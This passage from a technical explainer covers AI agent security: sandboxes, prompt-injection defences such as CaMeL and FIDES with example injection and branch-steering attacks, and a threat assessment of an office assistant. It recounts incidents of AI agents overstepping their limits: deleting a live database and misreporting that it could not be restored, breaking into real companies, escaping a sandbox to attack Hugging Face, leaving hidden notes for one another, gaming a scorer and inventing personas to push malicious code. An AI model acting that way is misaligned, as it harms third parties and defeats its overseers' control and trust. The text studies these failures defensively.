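Microsoft made MXC generally available on 7 October 2026, according to IlSoftware.it's *Windows 11 mette gli agenti AI in sandbox*. Exame's *Microsoft traz novas ferramentas de IA para o Windows* (2026) reports that Codex, GitHub Copilot and Nvidia's OpenShell already support it, and that Anthropic plans to. Microsoft postponed the tools that let administrators impose policies centrally and separate an agent's activity from an employee's. Exame also notes that each company still has to decide what its policies contain. For example, someone has to decide which folders a customer-service agent needs so that Windows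 can keep it out of the others.

Microsoft has judged MXC ready for general availability, but that judgement does not replace an independent test like the one Pirch and colleagues ran, in which small mistakes undid parts of otherwise effective sandboxes.

### Whether a sandbox is enough

Microsoft argues that agents should be contained because nobody can predict everything they will do. An agent may write new code for each request, so limiting what that code can access is more reliable than trying to predict it. A sandbox also works with existing agents, whatever model they use. NemoClaw stopped five attacks without any changes to OpenClaw.

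Li and colleagues reply that a sandbox confines the agent as a whole but does not provide protection within it. Untrusted text, private data and powerful tools still share one level of privilege, and the agent can still alter its own records. Pirch and colleagues reach a similar conclusion and recommend separate contexts for different tools and users, permissions for each skill, and logs that the agent cannot change. They add that each of the four assistants has different parts of the solution, so combining existing protections would improve security without new research.

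The evidence supports Li and Pirch for assistants that hold private data and account access. For a coding agent in a disposable virtual machine, with no network access or login details, containment is much closer to being enough. Most of the remaining danger is in the code the agent produces, which a developer can review before running it elsewhere.

Containment may also weaken as models improve. One reason Microsoft gives for adding micro-VMs is that research shows language models developing the ability to escape sandboxes. Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* describes human confirmation as a possible additional check on sensitive actions.

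A sandbox that holds every account a person uses protects the computer but leaves the accounts exposed to each other. A separate sandbox for each task, with a token for only the service that task needs, would apply least privilege to both the computer and the accounts. It would also take more work to set up, and a task that unexpectedly needed a second service would stop until someone granted access.

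## Designs that stop untrusted data from choosing actions

A sandbox treats a tool call the same way whether the user's request or a stranger's email led to it. Several research groups have designed controllers that distinguish the two cases. They assume that any model that reads hostile text may obey it, so they build the controller to keep such a model from choosing which tools run.

### Two models, one of them without tools

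Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed dividing the work between two models. The privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, but it never reads untrusted content. The quarantined model reads that content and has no tools. Ordinary code in the harness passes work between them. A request to summarize the latest email would go like this:

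1. The privileged model outputs a call to fetch the email. The harness runs the call and stores the text under a name, such as VAR1.
2. The privileged model, which sees only the name, outputs a request for a summary of VAR1.
3. The harness puts the email's text into a prompt for the quarantined model and stores the answer as VAR2.
4. The privileged model outputs an instruction to display VAR2, and the harness shows the summary to the user.

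Any instruction hidden in the email reaches only a model that cannot act on it. The harness must also keep the summary from the privileged model, because the summary may repeat the attacker's text. Willison allows one exception, for answers, such as a category, that the harness can check against a fixed list.

Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It is hard to build, and a single mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model undoes the protection. The summary can still mislead its reader, for example into pasting private data into a website.

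### CaMeL

The dual-model pattern has another gap, because the quarantined model's answers can become the arguments of tool calls. An attacker who cannot choose the tool may still choose the recipient of an email. In 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind pointed this out and built a system called CaMeL to address it. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how it works:

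1. The privileged model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted version of Python. It sees only the request, and no outside content.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the program needs something from untrusted text, the interpreter calls the quarantined model, which has to return a value of a stated type, such as an email address.
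4. The interpreter tags every value with its source and with the people allowed to read it. A value computed from other values inherits their tags.
5. Before each tool call, a policy checks the tags on the arguments. The harness then makes the call, refuses it or asks the user.

The policies are short Python functions, according to *CaMeLoT* (2026), which describes a successor to CaMeL. DeepMind calls the tags capabilities, but unlike Hardy's capabilities, which carry a right to use a resource, they only describe a piece of data.

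The design also has a privacy benefit. The privileged model needs to be powerful because it writes the program, but it never receives the user's files or mail. A smaller model on the user's own computer could read them.

### The report and Bob's note

Suppose a user types "send the report to the address in Bob's note", and the note is in a shared folder that outsiders can edit. The privileged model might write this program:

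```
note    = read_note("Bob")
address = ask_quarantined_model("Find Bob's email address",
                                note, type = email address)
report  = read_file("report")
send_email(recipient = address, attachment = report)
```

The interpreter tags the note as untrusted because of its source, and the address inherits that tag. It tags the report as trusted but private because the report comes from the user's own files. Only the user's request determined which tools to use and in what order.

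An attacker might add an instruction to the note telling the model to forward the user's mailbox. The instruction may influence the quarantined model, but that model has no tools and can return only an email address. No line of the program reads the mailbox, so the attack fails however it is worded. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), a formal analysis of these designs, also concludes that an injection cannot add a tool call to a dual-model agent.

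Another attacker might replace Bob's address with their own. The quarantined model correctly extracts the false address, and the program runs as the user intended. Under the plain dual-model pattern, the report goes to the attacker. In CaMeL, a policy can require a trusted recipient, so the harness would pause and show the user the address. But the user probably asked the controller to look up the address because they did not know it, so they may approve the false one.

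A stricter policy could accept only addresses from the user's contacts. That would block the false address, but it would also block a legitimate email if Bob were a new client. The tag records where an address came from, but the system cannot determine whether the address is really Bob's.

#### Branches in the program

Untrusted data can also influence a program that has branches. Suppose the user asks the controller to send the report only if the note says the deal has closed. Anyone who can edit the note then decides whether the report goes out. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* finds that branching on an untrusted value can still influence the agent even when every value has a tag. CaMeL has a strict mode that also tags whatever depends on such a branch, but the paper's analysis does not cover that mode.

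*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) gives an example in which CaMeL fails to mark a value because the program did not take the branch that would have marked it. This leaks one bit, which most systems of this kind tolerate. But agents can generate and run any code, and the paper argues that neither CaMeL nor Microsoft's FIDES, a similar system, offers a sound guarantee for such programs.

### Information-flow control and FIDES

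CaMeL's tags are a form of information-flow control, which computer scientists developed in the 1970s. Each piece of data has a label, a rule determines the label of anything derived from it, and a policy specifies where data with each label may go.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, apply this to agents with two kinds of label. Integrity is either trusted or untrusted. Confidentiality is a list of the people who may read the data. For data derived from *x* and *y*, the rule is:

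```
integrity = trusted, if x and y are both trusted
            untrusted, otherwise
readers   = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)
```

The symbol ∩ means the people on both lists. Two basic policies use these labels. The harness may take a consequential action only if the call and its arguments are trusted, and it may send data only to people on the data's list of readers.

Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives an example with no attacker. Alex asks an agent to answer his unread mail. Priya has emailed him the quarterly sales figures, and Marco, who isn't allowed to see them yet, has emailed to ask about them. Only Alex and Priya may read Priya's email, and only Alex and Marco may read Marco's. Because Alex is the only person allowed to read both, the harness must ask before it sends Marco a reply based on both emails. If Priya had copied Marco on her email, the harness could send the reply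 without asking.

The list of readers does not solve the problem in Bob's case. The policy would stop the email to the attacker, who is not on the report's list, but it would also stop the email the user wanted if Bob is not on the list either.

#### How FIDES differs from CaMeL

Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built these rules into FIDES. Its planning model chooses one action at a time and can adjust to the results of earlier actions, whereas CaMeL writes the whole program in advance.

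When a tool returns data that would make the context window untrusted, the harness stores that data in a variable and shows the main model only the variable's name. Trusted parts of the same result stay visible. The main model can have a quarantined model answer a question about the stored data. The main model can also read the data directly, but this makes the context untrusted, and the policies block any later call that requires a trusted context.

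A policy can set different rules for different arguments of the same call. For example, it may require the recipient of a message to be trusted but allow the text to come from a web search.

FIDES controls the direct movement of data, but someone who can see which tools the agent calls, and in what order, may still learn something about the private data that influenced those choices. Costa and colleagues considered a stronger guarantee but rejected it because it would forbid almost any publicly visible action after the agent had read something private.

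### Tasks that depend on what the agent reads

Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if the same tool calls complete it whatever the data contains. For example, an agent can forward the three latest emails to a colleague without reading them. A task is data-dependent if the right calls depend on the content, as when a user asks the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and create a calendar event if there is one.

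FIDES can handle the meeting by limiting the information that reaches the planning model. The quarantined model reads the emails and may output only yes or no. If the output is yes, the quarantined model extracts the date, time and participants into a variable. The harness passes that variable to the calendar tool without showing it to the planning model.

An attacker can still create a false meeting this way, and the event could contain text from the other two emails. Unlike the event in the Gemini calendar attack, it could not contain the user's other appointments, because the quarantined model never received them.

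Some tasks need more than a yes-or-no answer. If a user asks a coding agent to follow an installation guide, the agent is supposed to take its actions from the guide. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, introduces a paper by eleven researchers who openly accept this limit. Their designs make an agent more secure by preventing it from solving arbitrary tasks.

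### Results on AgentDojo

The AgentDojo benchmark measures both security and usefulness. It simulates an office workspace, a travel service, a bank and the messaging program Slack. Costa and colleagues used its 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attack goals, pairing each task with every attack goal in the same environment. The attacker knew which tools the agent had.

The table shows their results with GPT-4o, averaged over five runs. The last column is the average across the four environments with no attack. In the "variables only" design, the model never sees untrusted data and cannot ask questions about it.

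| Design | Policy checks | Successful attacks | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent | Off | 152 | 84.3% |
| Basic agent | On | 0 | 41.9% |
| Variables only | Off | 0 | 46.5% |
| Variables only | On | 0 | 45.9% |
| FIDES | Off | 21 | 60.6% |
| FIDES | On | 0 | 50.0% |

Policy checks stopped every attack even on the basic agent, but they halved the number of tasks it completed. FIDES recovered about 8 percentage points of that loss. With the stronger model o1, FIDES's advantage over the basic agent with checks grew to 16 percentage points because o1 made better use of the variables. A much simpler defence, in which the model discards the tools it doesn't need before it starts the task, let 20 attacks through.

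With GPT-4o, FIDES with policy checks reduced task completion more in banking than in workspace tasks. Completion fell from 98.8 per cent for the unprotected agent to 52.5 per cent in banking, and from 75.0 to 59.0 per cent in workspace tasks. About 44 per cent of the banking tasks are data-dependent, compared with 5 per cent of the workspace tasks. Many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, and the policies blocked these tasks as intended.

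With policy checks on, FIDES completed 50.2 per cent of tasks under attack, almost the same as without attacks. The unprotected agent's completion rate fell under attack, but only to 72.0 per cent. A company that counted only completed tasks would therefore prefer the unprotected agent even during an attack.

The zeros in the table mean that no attack broke the policies, but a user might still object to some of what the policies allowed. AgentDojo's own scoring counted three successful attacks against FIDES with checks on. The researchers reviewed such cases by hand and excluded those where, for example, the policies allowed the action or the attack changed only some text. They also labelled as untrusted every field that any AgentDojo attack uses, so no attack could come from a field wrongly marked as trusted. Developers of a real product would not know in advance which fields attacks would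 use.

#### CaMeL and later systems

DeepMind claimed that CaMeL "effectively solves" AgentDojo. Independent results support this for security but not for usefulness. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but that CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. SecureClaw, which keeps the usual loop of tool calls, completed 59 but let a few attacks through. Another system, Progent, also completed 59. SecureClaw's developers ran the comparison and had to adapt CaMeL's code, which may have lowered CaMeL's score.

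*AutoDojo* (2026) tested CaMeL and a similar defence called DRIFT on newer models. Some agents using these defences completed fewer than 30 per cent of the ordinary tasks. A few attacks also succeeded (6.4 per cent in one case), so the perfect score in the SecureClaw comparison may not hold for every model and attack.

*Bounded Agents* (2026) describes a better way to test designs that assume a compromised model. The test inserts the attacker's tool call directly instead of trying to deceive the model, so the result depends mainly on whether the software blocks the call. A defence that does well only because the model ignored the attack would get much less credit in this test.

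### Agents that operate a screen

Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, applied CaMeL to agents that click through graphical programs. Such an agent normally has to look at the screen before each action, which can make it hard to plan in advance, but they found that many screens are predictable enough to plan for. Their planning model writes a program with branches for what might appear, such as a login page or a cookie notice. A quarantined vision model reports what is on the screen, and the interpreter follows the matching branch.

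These plans average 41.1 tool calls and 39.7 branches, and about half of their steps are fallbacks that a given run never uses. The plans CaMeL writes for AgentDojo average 4.9 tool calls and 3.7 branches.

The researchers tested the design on OSWorld, a set of tasks in ordinary desktop programs. A small open-weight model succeeded on 24.4 per cent of tasks without the design. With it, the model succeeded on 22.0 per cent when allowed one attempt per task and 29.0 per cent when allowed three. The researchers report an improvement of up to 19 per cent, which relies on the three-attempt figure. Claude Sonnet 4.5's results fell further. Of 109 tasks that it could do without protection, the protected version completed 28 per cent on the first attempt and 57 per cent within five.

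An attacker cannot add a step to the plan but can influence which branch the interpreter takes. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. In their demonstration, an advertisement imitated a cookie notice. The plan included a step to dismiss cookie notices, so the agent clicked on the advertisement and went to a site the attacker controlled.

The researchers tried to stop this by comparing the screenshot with the page's code and by having a second model check the result, but their attacks got past both defences. CaMeL's policies are hard to apply here because the same "click at this position" could close a notice, approve a payment or open a malicious site.

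### Use in products

In May 2026, Microsoft added FIDES to its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, as an experimental feature. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes an agent that reads public bug reports. One report contains an instruction to read a file of passwords and post its contents as a public comment. The harness lets the agent read the file, which puts private data in the agent's context. The comment tool accepts only public data, so the harness blocks the comment or asks a person to approve it, even if the model has already obeyed the attacker.

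Developers have to label each source of data, and the framework treats any tool without a label as trusted and public, so forgetting a label removes the protection without warning. Treating unlabelled tools as untrusted would be safer, and Microsoft has asked developers whether it should make that the default. One untrusted document also makes the rest of the run untrusted unless the developer removes that document from the context.

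GitHub's tool server can now attach labels to its results, and GitHub's command-line agent, Copilot CLI, has experimental support for checking them. The labels mark content from public repositories as public and untrusted, and content from private ones as private and trusted. An agent that has read both kinds cannot post publicly without review, which blocks the combination Willison called the lethal trifecta. Marking everything in a private repository as trusted is risky because a colleague may have copied an outsider's text into it. Copilot CLI's checks cover only some of GitHub's tools and none from other tool servers.

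Both of Microsoft's articles describe working software, but neither measures how many attacks it stops or how often it interrupts legitimate work.

In systems with several agents, one agent may pass an attacker's text to another. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends CaMeL to these systems. *CaMeLoT* adds checks on the program before it runs, so a harness could reject a program that breaks a policy before making any tool call.

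### Isolated applications and task-scoped capabilities

A harness can also limit attacks by keeping applications apart. The research system IsolateGPT gives each application its own model session and memory, and a trusted hub passes messages between them. In the attack by Invariant Labs, the description of an addition tool changed where a mail tool sent messages. If the two tools ran in separate sessions, the model writing the email would never read that description. Isolation doesn't help when a task requires one application to use another's data, since the hub then has to pass the data on.

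A task-scoped capability gives the controller access to a resource for one task only. It applies Hardy's solution for the compiler, in which a program holds a separate capability for each file it may use. For the report, the harness could grant permission to read one note and one file and to send one email. A planted instruction to forward the mailbox would then fail because the task would have no permission to open the mailbox. The false address would still work unless the permission to send email specified the recipient.

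#### AgenticOS

*AgenticOS* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes an entire operating system built around this idea. Before an agent starts, it must submit a manifest that lists its inputs, its permitted outputs, the network addresses it needs and the actions that require a person's approval. The system then creates an isolated environment with only the functions the manifest calls for. If the manifest lists no network addresses, the environment contains no code for opening a connection.

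A separate gateway holds the passwords and keys and carries out approved actions. The agent can request a specific operation, such as sending a message, but it cannot open a raw connection or copy a password. This would prevent an attacker from stealing the passwords and keys even if they completely controlled the agent.

The design depends on the manifest being correct. Zhao and colleagues assume that manifests and policies come from a trusted source, but for many tasks nobody has a complete list of what the agent will need, such as Bob's address, before it starts. Without his address, the manifest would have to allow any recipient or require approval, so AgenticOS leaves the user with the same decision as CaMeL.

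#### AgentKernel

Besides controlling content and memory, the security layer in *AgentKernel* would give agents cryptographic identities, so that an agent could verify who authorized a task it receives. The layer would also monitor what a tool's child processes do, which cannot be detected by checking the tool's arguments.

These controls are easier to enforce when fixed code can do the work, such as checking a signature or blocking access to a file. Judging how risky a document is, or whether an action matches the user's intention, usually requires a language model. The system's security then depends on that model, which an attacker can also try to deceive.

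The paper claims that FIDES would make agents more capable, because operators could safely give them broader permissions. The AgentDojo results offer only limited support for this. FIDES completed more tasks than a basic agent under similar policies, but far fewer than an agent with no policies. Operators might still give a protected agent permissions that they would refuse an unprotected one, but AgentDojo does not measure this.

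Neither *AgenticOS* nor *AgentKernel* lists an experiment among its contributions, so both are still proposals. Researchers have tested CaMeL and FIDES against attacks and measured how well they complete tasks. *AgenticOS* does not specify which technology would isolate the agent, but its guarantees depend on that choice. Pirch and colleagues found that small mistakes in working assistants defeated protections that were sound in theory, and an operating system has many more places for such mistakes.

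### What these designs cost

Someone has to write a policy for every tool and keep it up to date. DeepMind lists this among CaMeL's limitations. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, says he has trouble thinking through such policies. A company can write the policies once for a fixed process, such as sorting bug reports. A personal assistant that gains new tools every month would need good default policies from its vendor, or most of its users would have none.

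These designs can also use more tokens and slow agents down. In the screen-based tests, the CaMeL version used 1.88 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent. The FIDES version used 29.6 times as many because it sent the full history to the planning model before every step. Screen-based tasks have an unusually large number of steps, so the difference should be smaller for short office tasks. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, describes the added delay as substantial and a problem for agents that have to respond quickly.

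When a policy blocks an action, the user often has to decide whether to allow it, and frequent requests would cause approval fatigue here too. Microsoft argues that labels reduce the number of prompts, since the harness can automatically allow any action the policies permit. Labels can also make each prompt more useful by letting it show where the data came from and who would gain access to it.

For Bob's report, the prompt could show that the address came from a shared note and that its owner has never had access to the report. The user would then have a reason to call Bob before approving the email.

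## Controllers that exceed their task without an attacker

CaMeL and FIDES protect users from other people's instructions. But a controller can also do damage while working on what its user asked for, with nothing hostile in its context window. A security analyst who looks only for ways an attacker could get in will miss this risk.

Without an attacker, a controller can still cause harm by making a plain mistake, such as deleting the wrong records, by treating something off-limits as permitted, or by pursuing the user's goal through means that nobody authorised. Li and colleagues saw a small example of the last when one tool blocked a forbidden write and Gemini CLI's agent completed it with another. In the summer of 2026, two AI developers and a government institute disclosed much larger examples.

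### A deleted database

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. He had told the agent to change nothing without his permission, but it deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent then told him that he could not restore the data, but he tried and succeeded.

In its later messages, the agent attributed the deletion to panic. A model can generate that explanation whether or not it is true, so it is poor evidence of the cause. The accident was possible because the freeze existed only as text in the conversation and the agent had permission to delete the database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and announced that the product would keep development databases separate from live ones. With that separation, the same mistake would destroy only test data.

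### Real companies mistaken for a simulation

Developers often measure a model's hacking ability with a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model has to break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises in which the model was told in its prompt that everything was simulated and that it had no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment.

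In July 2026, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had broken into the real systems of an outside organisation. Three organisations were affected. The review followed OpenAI's disclosure of a similar problem.

| Model | What it reached | What it did about signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | A company that shared its name with the fictional target, including several hundred rows of live data | Recognised that the system was real and continued |
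| Claude Mythos 5 (one run) | 15 systems that installed a harmful package it had published, and further systems at a security company | Considered the possibility, then wrongly concluded that everything was simulated |
| An internal research model (one run) | One company's web application, after scanning about 9,000 targets | Concluded that the target was real and stopped |

Mythos 5 is the clearest case of a model misreading a limit. Early in the run, it wrote in its reasoning that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then argued that the internet was fake, partly because the date on the computers was 2026. Opus 4.7's behavior is harder to excuse as a misreading. In two of its four runs, it dismissed the real company as part of the exercise, but in the other two it continued without doing so.

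Both companies assumed that a network block was in place, but it was missing. The prompt made matters worse because the models took its false statement about internet access as evidence that their targets were simulated. It also set no limits on where they could look for the hidden text. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed the intrusions and might never have learned of them without the review.

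Anthropic observes that only the newest of the three models stopped by itself, which would fit a trend of improvement, but warns that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison.

### The Hugging Face incident

The agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, had a more accurate picture of their limits. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. The test ran in a sandbox without direct internet access, and OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking.

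The agents could still reach an internal service that supplied software packages. The service was connected to the internet, and many test runs shared one login for it. OpenAI explains in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) that agents exploited previously unknown flaws in the service to get online, then used login details that other people had accidentally published. They ran code on 41 of the production workers that process Hugging Face's datasets, copied four private code repositories and gained administrator-level access to part of Hugging Face's infrastructure. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its own customers' data.

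#### Warnings before the break-in

The behaviour had begun two months earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from the technical report that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs of it.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Response |
|---|---|---|
| By 26 May | Agents in training left notes for one another in the package service and reached the internet through it | An internal team noticed some of this activity |
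| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged network scanning from an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advised that the run could continue |
| 4–5 July | The service failed under heavy use, and investigators found that agents had administrator access to it | OpenAI replaced the service, fixed the flaw and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July |
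| 19–20 July | A new alert pointed to activity inside OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI connected it to Hugging Face and stopped the tests |

OpenAI discovered its part in the break-in a week after it ended and four days after the victim announced it. The July repair closed one flaw but left the sandbox connected to a service that could reach the internet. The leaders of the response did not know how much the agents were communicating.

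#### What the agents were trying to do

OpenAI invited two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research to examine the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) count roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged over 70,000 messages and files through the package service, although OpenAI had meant every agent to work alone. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

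ExploitGym's instructions allowed each agent to use only one specified flaw. For many tasks that flaw did not lead to a solution, so the agents looked for ways to cheat. Within hours they had worked out how to calculate the answers. They did not simply submit them, because they expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and reject any answer obtained the wrong way. Hundreds of agents attacked a company, largely to learn about this scorer, which OpenAI's version of the test did not have.

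The two reports differ slightly on this motive. OpenAI describes agents looking for solutions to their tasks, while Wijk and colleagues found that most were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked. This finding comes from a language model's reading of 100 transcripts, and they did not have time to check that reading carefully. An agent could also easily have been looking for both.

The agents' written reasoning shows that many of them understood the limits. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra". Another acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope but continued, giving the reason "task impossible, peers doing it". One agent refused to take part. In about 1,300 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found three to six agents that considered alerting a person, but none that tried.

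About 5 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises and far more text than they could read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for much of the analysis, even though some of the agents had run on it. The counts of agents and messages are therefore more reliable than the findings about motives.

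Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the incident, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026). The company still had to respond as it would to any break-in, including by replacing stolen credentials.

### The UK institute's 122 runs

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident the same month. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs in which seven models attempted hacking exercises on simulated networks. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

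In the most serious case, an agent proposed malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to persuade the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm but acknowledges that in several cases only a person's vigilance prevented it.

AISI's agents reached the internet without escaping their sandbox, because the institute had deliberately left internet access on so that they could download tools. It had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking. According to the legal news service Out-Law, it had not told the agents what they were forbidden to do online. The activity began on 25 July. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran, but general security monitoring flagged unusual outgoing traffic on 28 July, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour.

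Ten runs out of 122 is about 8 per cent, but that is not the rate at which controllers misbehave in ordinary use:

- The agents' assignment was to break into computers, which few users ask for.
- AISI had removed safeguards that the commercial versions of these models have.
- Some prompts wrongly led the agent to conclude that it could not succeed within the rules.
- The runs were not independent. One agent left accounts and instructions online, and later agents found and used them.
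- Most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained effort by a single agent.

Anthropic's review shows how much the conditions matter. It found successful break-ins in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. That figure is not a rate for ordinary use either, and unlike AISI's count, it excludes failed attempts.

### The confused deputy and the insider

Hardy's compiler did harm because an outsider directed its authority at the wrong file. These incidents involved no outsider and look more like what security staff call an insider threat, in which someone with legitimate access causes harm, deliberately or through carelessness. Whether an outsider is involved determines which defences help.

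| Defence | When a stranger's text steers the controller | When the controller exceeds its task by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Filters for planted instructions | Stop some attacks | Have nothing to detect |
| Training to ignore commands in tool results | Makes attacks less likely to succeed | Does not restrain the pursuit of the user's own goal |
| Labels that record where data came from | Block actions that untrusted data caused | May pass the action, because it follows from the user's request |
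| Least privilege | Limits what the attacker can reach | Limits what the controller can reach |
| Network limits | Close routes for stolen data | Close routes to other people's systems |

The Hugging Face incident partly crosses this line. Agents that found the shared messages were reading requests from strangers, and Wijk and colleagues think some may have taken these as instructions. A harness that treated the messages as untrusted data might have slowed the recruitment of later agents, but it would not have stopped the first ones, which started looking for a way out before anyone had written to them.

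Network limits also have to cover indirect routes. AISI left internet access open on purpose, and Anthropic and Irregular left it open by mistake. OpenAI blocked direct access, but the block failed because a permitted service could itself reach the internet. OpenAI has since removed that service from the test environment, and its report recommends several independent controls for each security objective, so that one flaw is not enough to defeat it.

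Employers also look for motives in human insiders, such as debts or a grievance, and rely on the threat of dismissal. Neither approach applies to AI models. Anthropic found no sign that its models were pursuing a goal of their own, so there was no motive to detect beyond the task. Models can also number in the hundreds and share every discovery within minutes, which is rare among human insiders. Restricting access and watching for unusual activity, which don't depend on motive, transfer to models much better.

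### Faulty tests or a property of the models

Anthropic considers its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to an alignment failure, in which a model's behaviour differs from what people want. Good evidence supports this reading. A working network block would have prevented all three of Anthropic's incidents. At OpenAI, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. Agents with solvable tasks had much less reason to look for a way out.

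OpenAI also repeated the test with the harness and system prompt from its products. In preliminary results, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure outside the task could fall to less than a hundredth of its previous level. The practical value of this reduction depends on the starting rate. If one run in ten had misbehaved before, up to one in a thousand still would, and OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in the July tests.

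Other evidence points to the models as the cause. On 8 May, an agent filling in a spreadsheet made the first known attempt to get out through OpenAI's package service. It needed linked documents that it could not open, which could easily happen in an office. At AISI, some agents broke the limits even when they had what they needed to solve the exercise properly. Models from two developers behaved this way, and Opus 4.7 continued after recognising that its target was real.

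OpenAI's report also suggests that training can make this behaviour more likely by rewarding it. During training, one agent had to publish a post with a particular time on it, but the interface had no way to set the time. The agent gave itself administrator rights on the machine, changed the time and received a reward for completing the task. OpenAI found that such probing became more common over one of the training runs behind the research model.

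The two readings are compatible because the test configurations determined what the agents could reach, while training influenced whether they would try. OpenAI's account is that it had rewarded a model for persistence and, unintentionally, for getting around obstacles, which suggests a more specific cause than general capability. If so, better training could reduce the problem, but a model that never looks for another route would be much less useful.

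One of the independent investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "a major warning shot". This is a personal judgement about where the technology is heading, which the incidents alone cannot confirm. METR wants outside researchers to determine whether particular training runs reinforced such behaviour and whether a developer's fixes address the cause. The Decoder reports that this could take weeks or months. The investigation by Wijk and colleagues did not cover training, so the only evidence about its role comes from OpenAI.

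## A worked assessment of an office assistant

Suppose a consultancy gives each employee an assistant to answer mail, arrange meetings and look things up. The assistant reads the employee's mail, calendar and files, fetches web pages, and sends mail and calendar invitations. It acts through the employee's own accounts. It keeps no notes between sessions and can't run code or install extensions. Only the firm's staff can edit the files it reads.

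### Assets, attackers and trust boundaries

The firm's private data includes client contracts, email negotiations and a calendar that shows who is meeting whom. The employee's name also needs protection, because colleagues and clients act on messages from her account. Her email and calendar must stay complete and accurate, and the access tokens for her accounts must stay secret.

Anyone who knows the employee's email address can put text in her mailbox, or in her calendar by inviting her to a meeting. A website's owner controls what the assistant reads there, and on many sites anyone can add a comment. A dishonest colleague, or a stranger using a colleague's account, can avoid rules that apply only to outsiders. The assistant can also do harm without an attacker by misreading a request.

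Text and data cross trust boundaries at four points. An outsider's text enters the mailbox, the calendar or a web result. The harness copies it into the context window, next to private data. The model outputs a tool call, which the harness carries out with the employee's permissions. Finally, a message, an invitation or a web request leaves the firm. The firm can't control what outsiders write, so checks are most reliable at the last two points.

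### What each tool can do

| Tool | Untrusted source | Private store | Outbound channel | Can destroy records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mail | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, by deleting messages |
| Calendar | Yes | Yes | Yes, through invitations | Yes, by cancelling meetings |
| Files | No, while only staff can edit them | Yes | No, read-only | No |
| Web | Yes | No | Yes, because an address can contain data | No |

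The firm did not ask for deletion or cancellation, but the vendor included both in the same tools. An assessor should therefore list every operation that a tool and its token allow, including those the firm does not plan to use.

### Counting the combinations

Data theft requires an untrusted source, a store of private data and an outbound channel, which Willison called the lethal trifecta. The assistant has three of each, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 combinations. In one, text on a web page leads the assistant to read a contract from the files and email it to a stranger.

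| Setup | Sources × stores × channels | Combinations | Possible without approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| As delivered | 3 × 3 × 3 | 27 | 27 |
| Web requests cannot carry data out | 3 × 3 × 2 | 18 | 18 |
| Messages and invitations to outsiders also need approval | 3 × 3 × 2 | 18 | 0 |
| As delivered, but outsiders can edit shared files | 4 × 3 × 3 | 36 | 36 |

#### Confining web requests

The first change is hard to get right, because ZombieAgent and EchoLeak both got data out despite limits on web addresses. It is safer to fetch web pages in a separate session that has never held private data.

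*Agentic AI and Security* (2025) recommends dividing research between two sessions. The first session writes down what it needs to find out, and a person reads that plan. A new session with web access carries out the plan, and the person reads its results before the first session continues. The person has to read the plan carefully, because any private data in it could leave the firm in a web search. The chat window also must not load images from the web, because EchoLeak used image loading to send data out.

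#### Requiring approval

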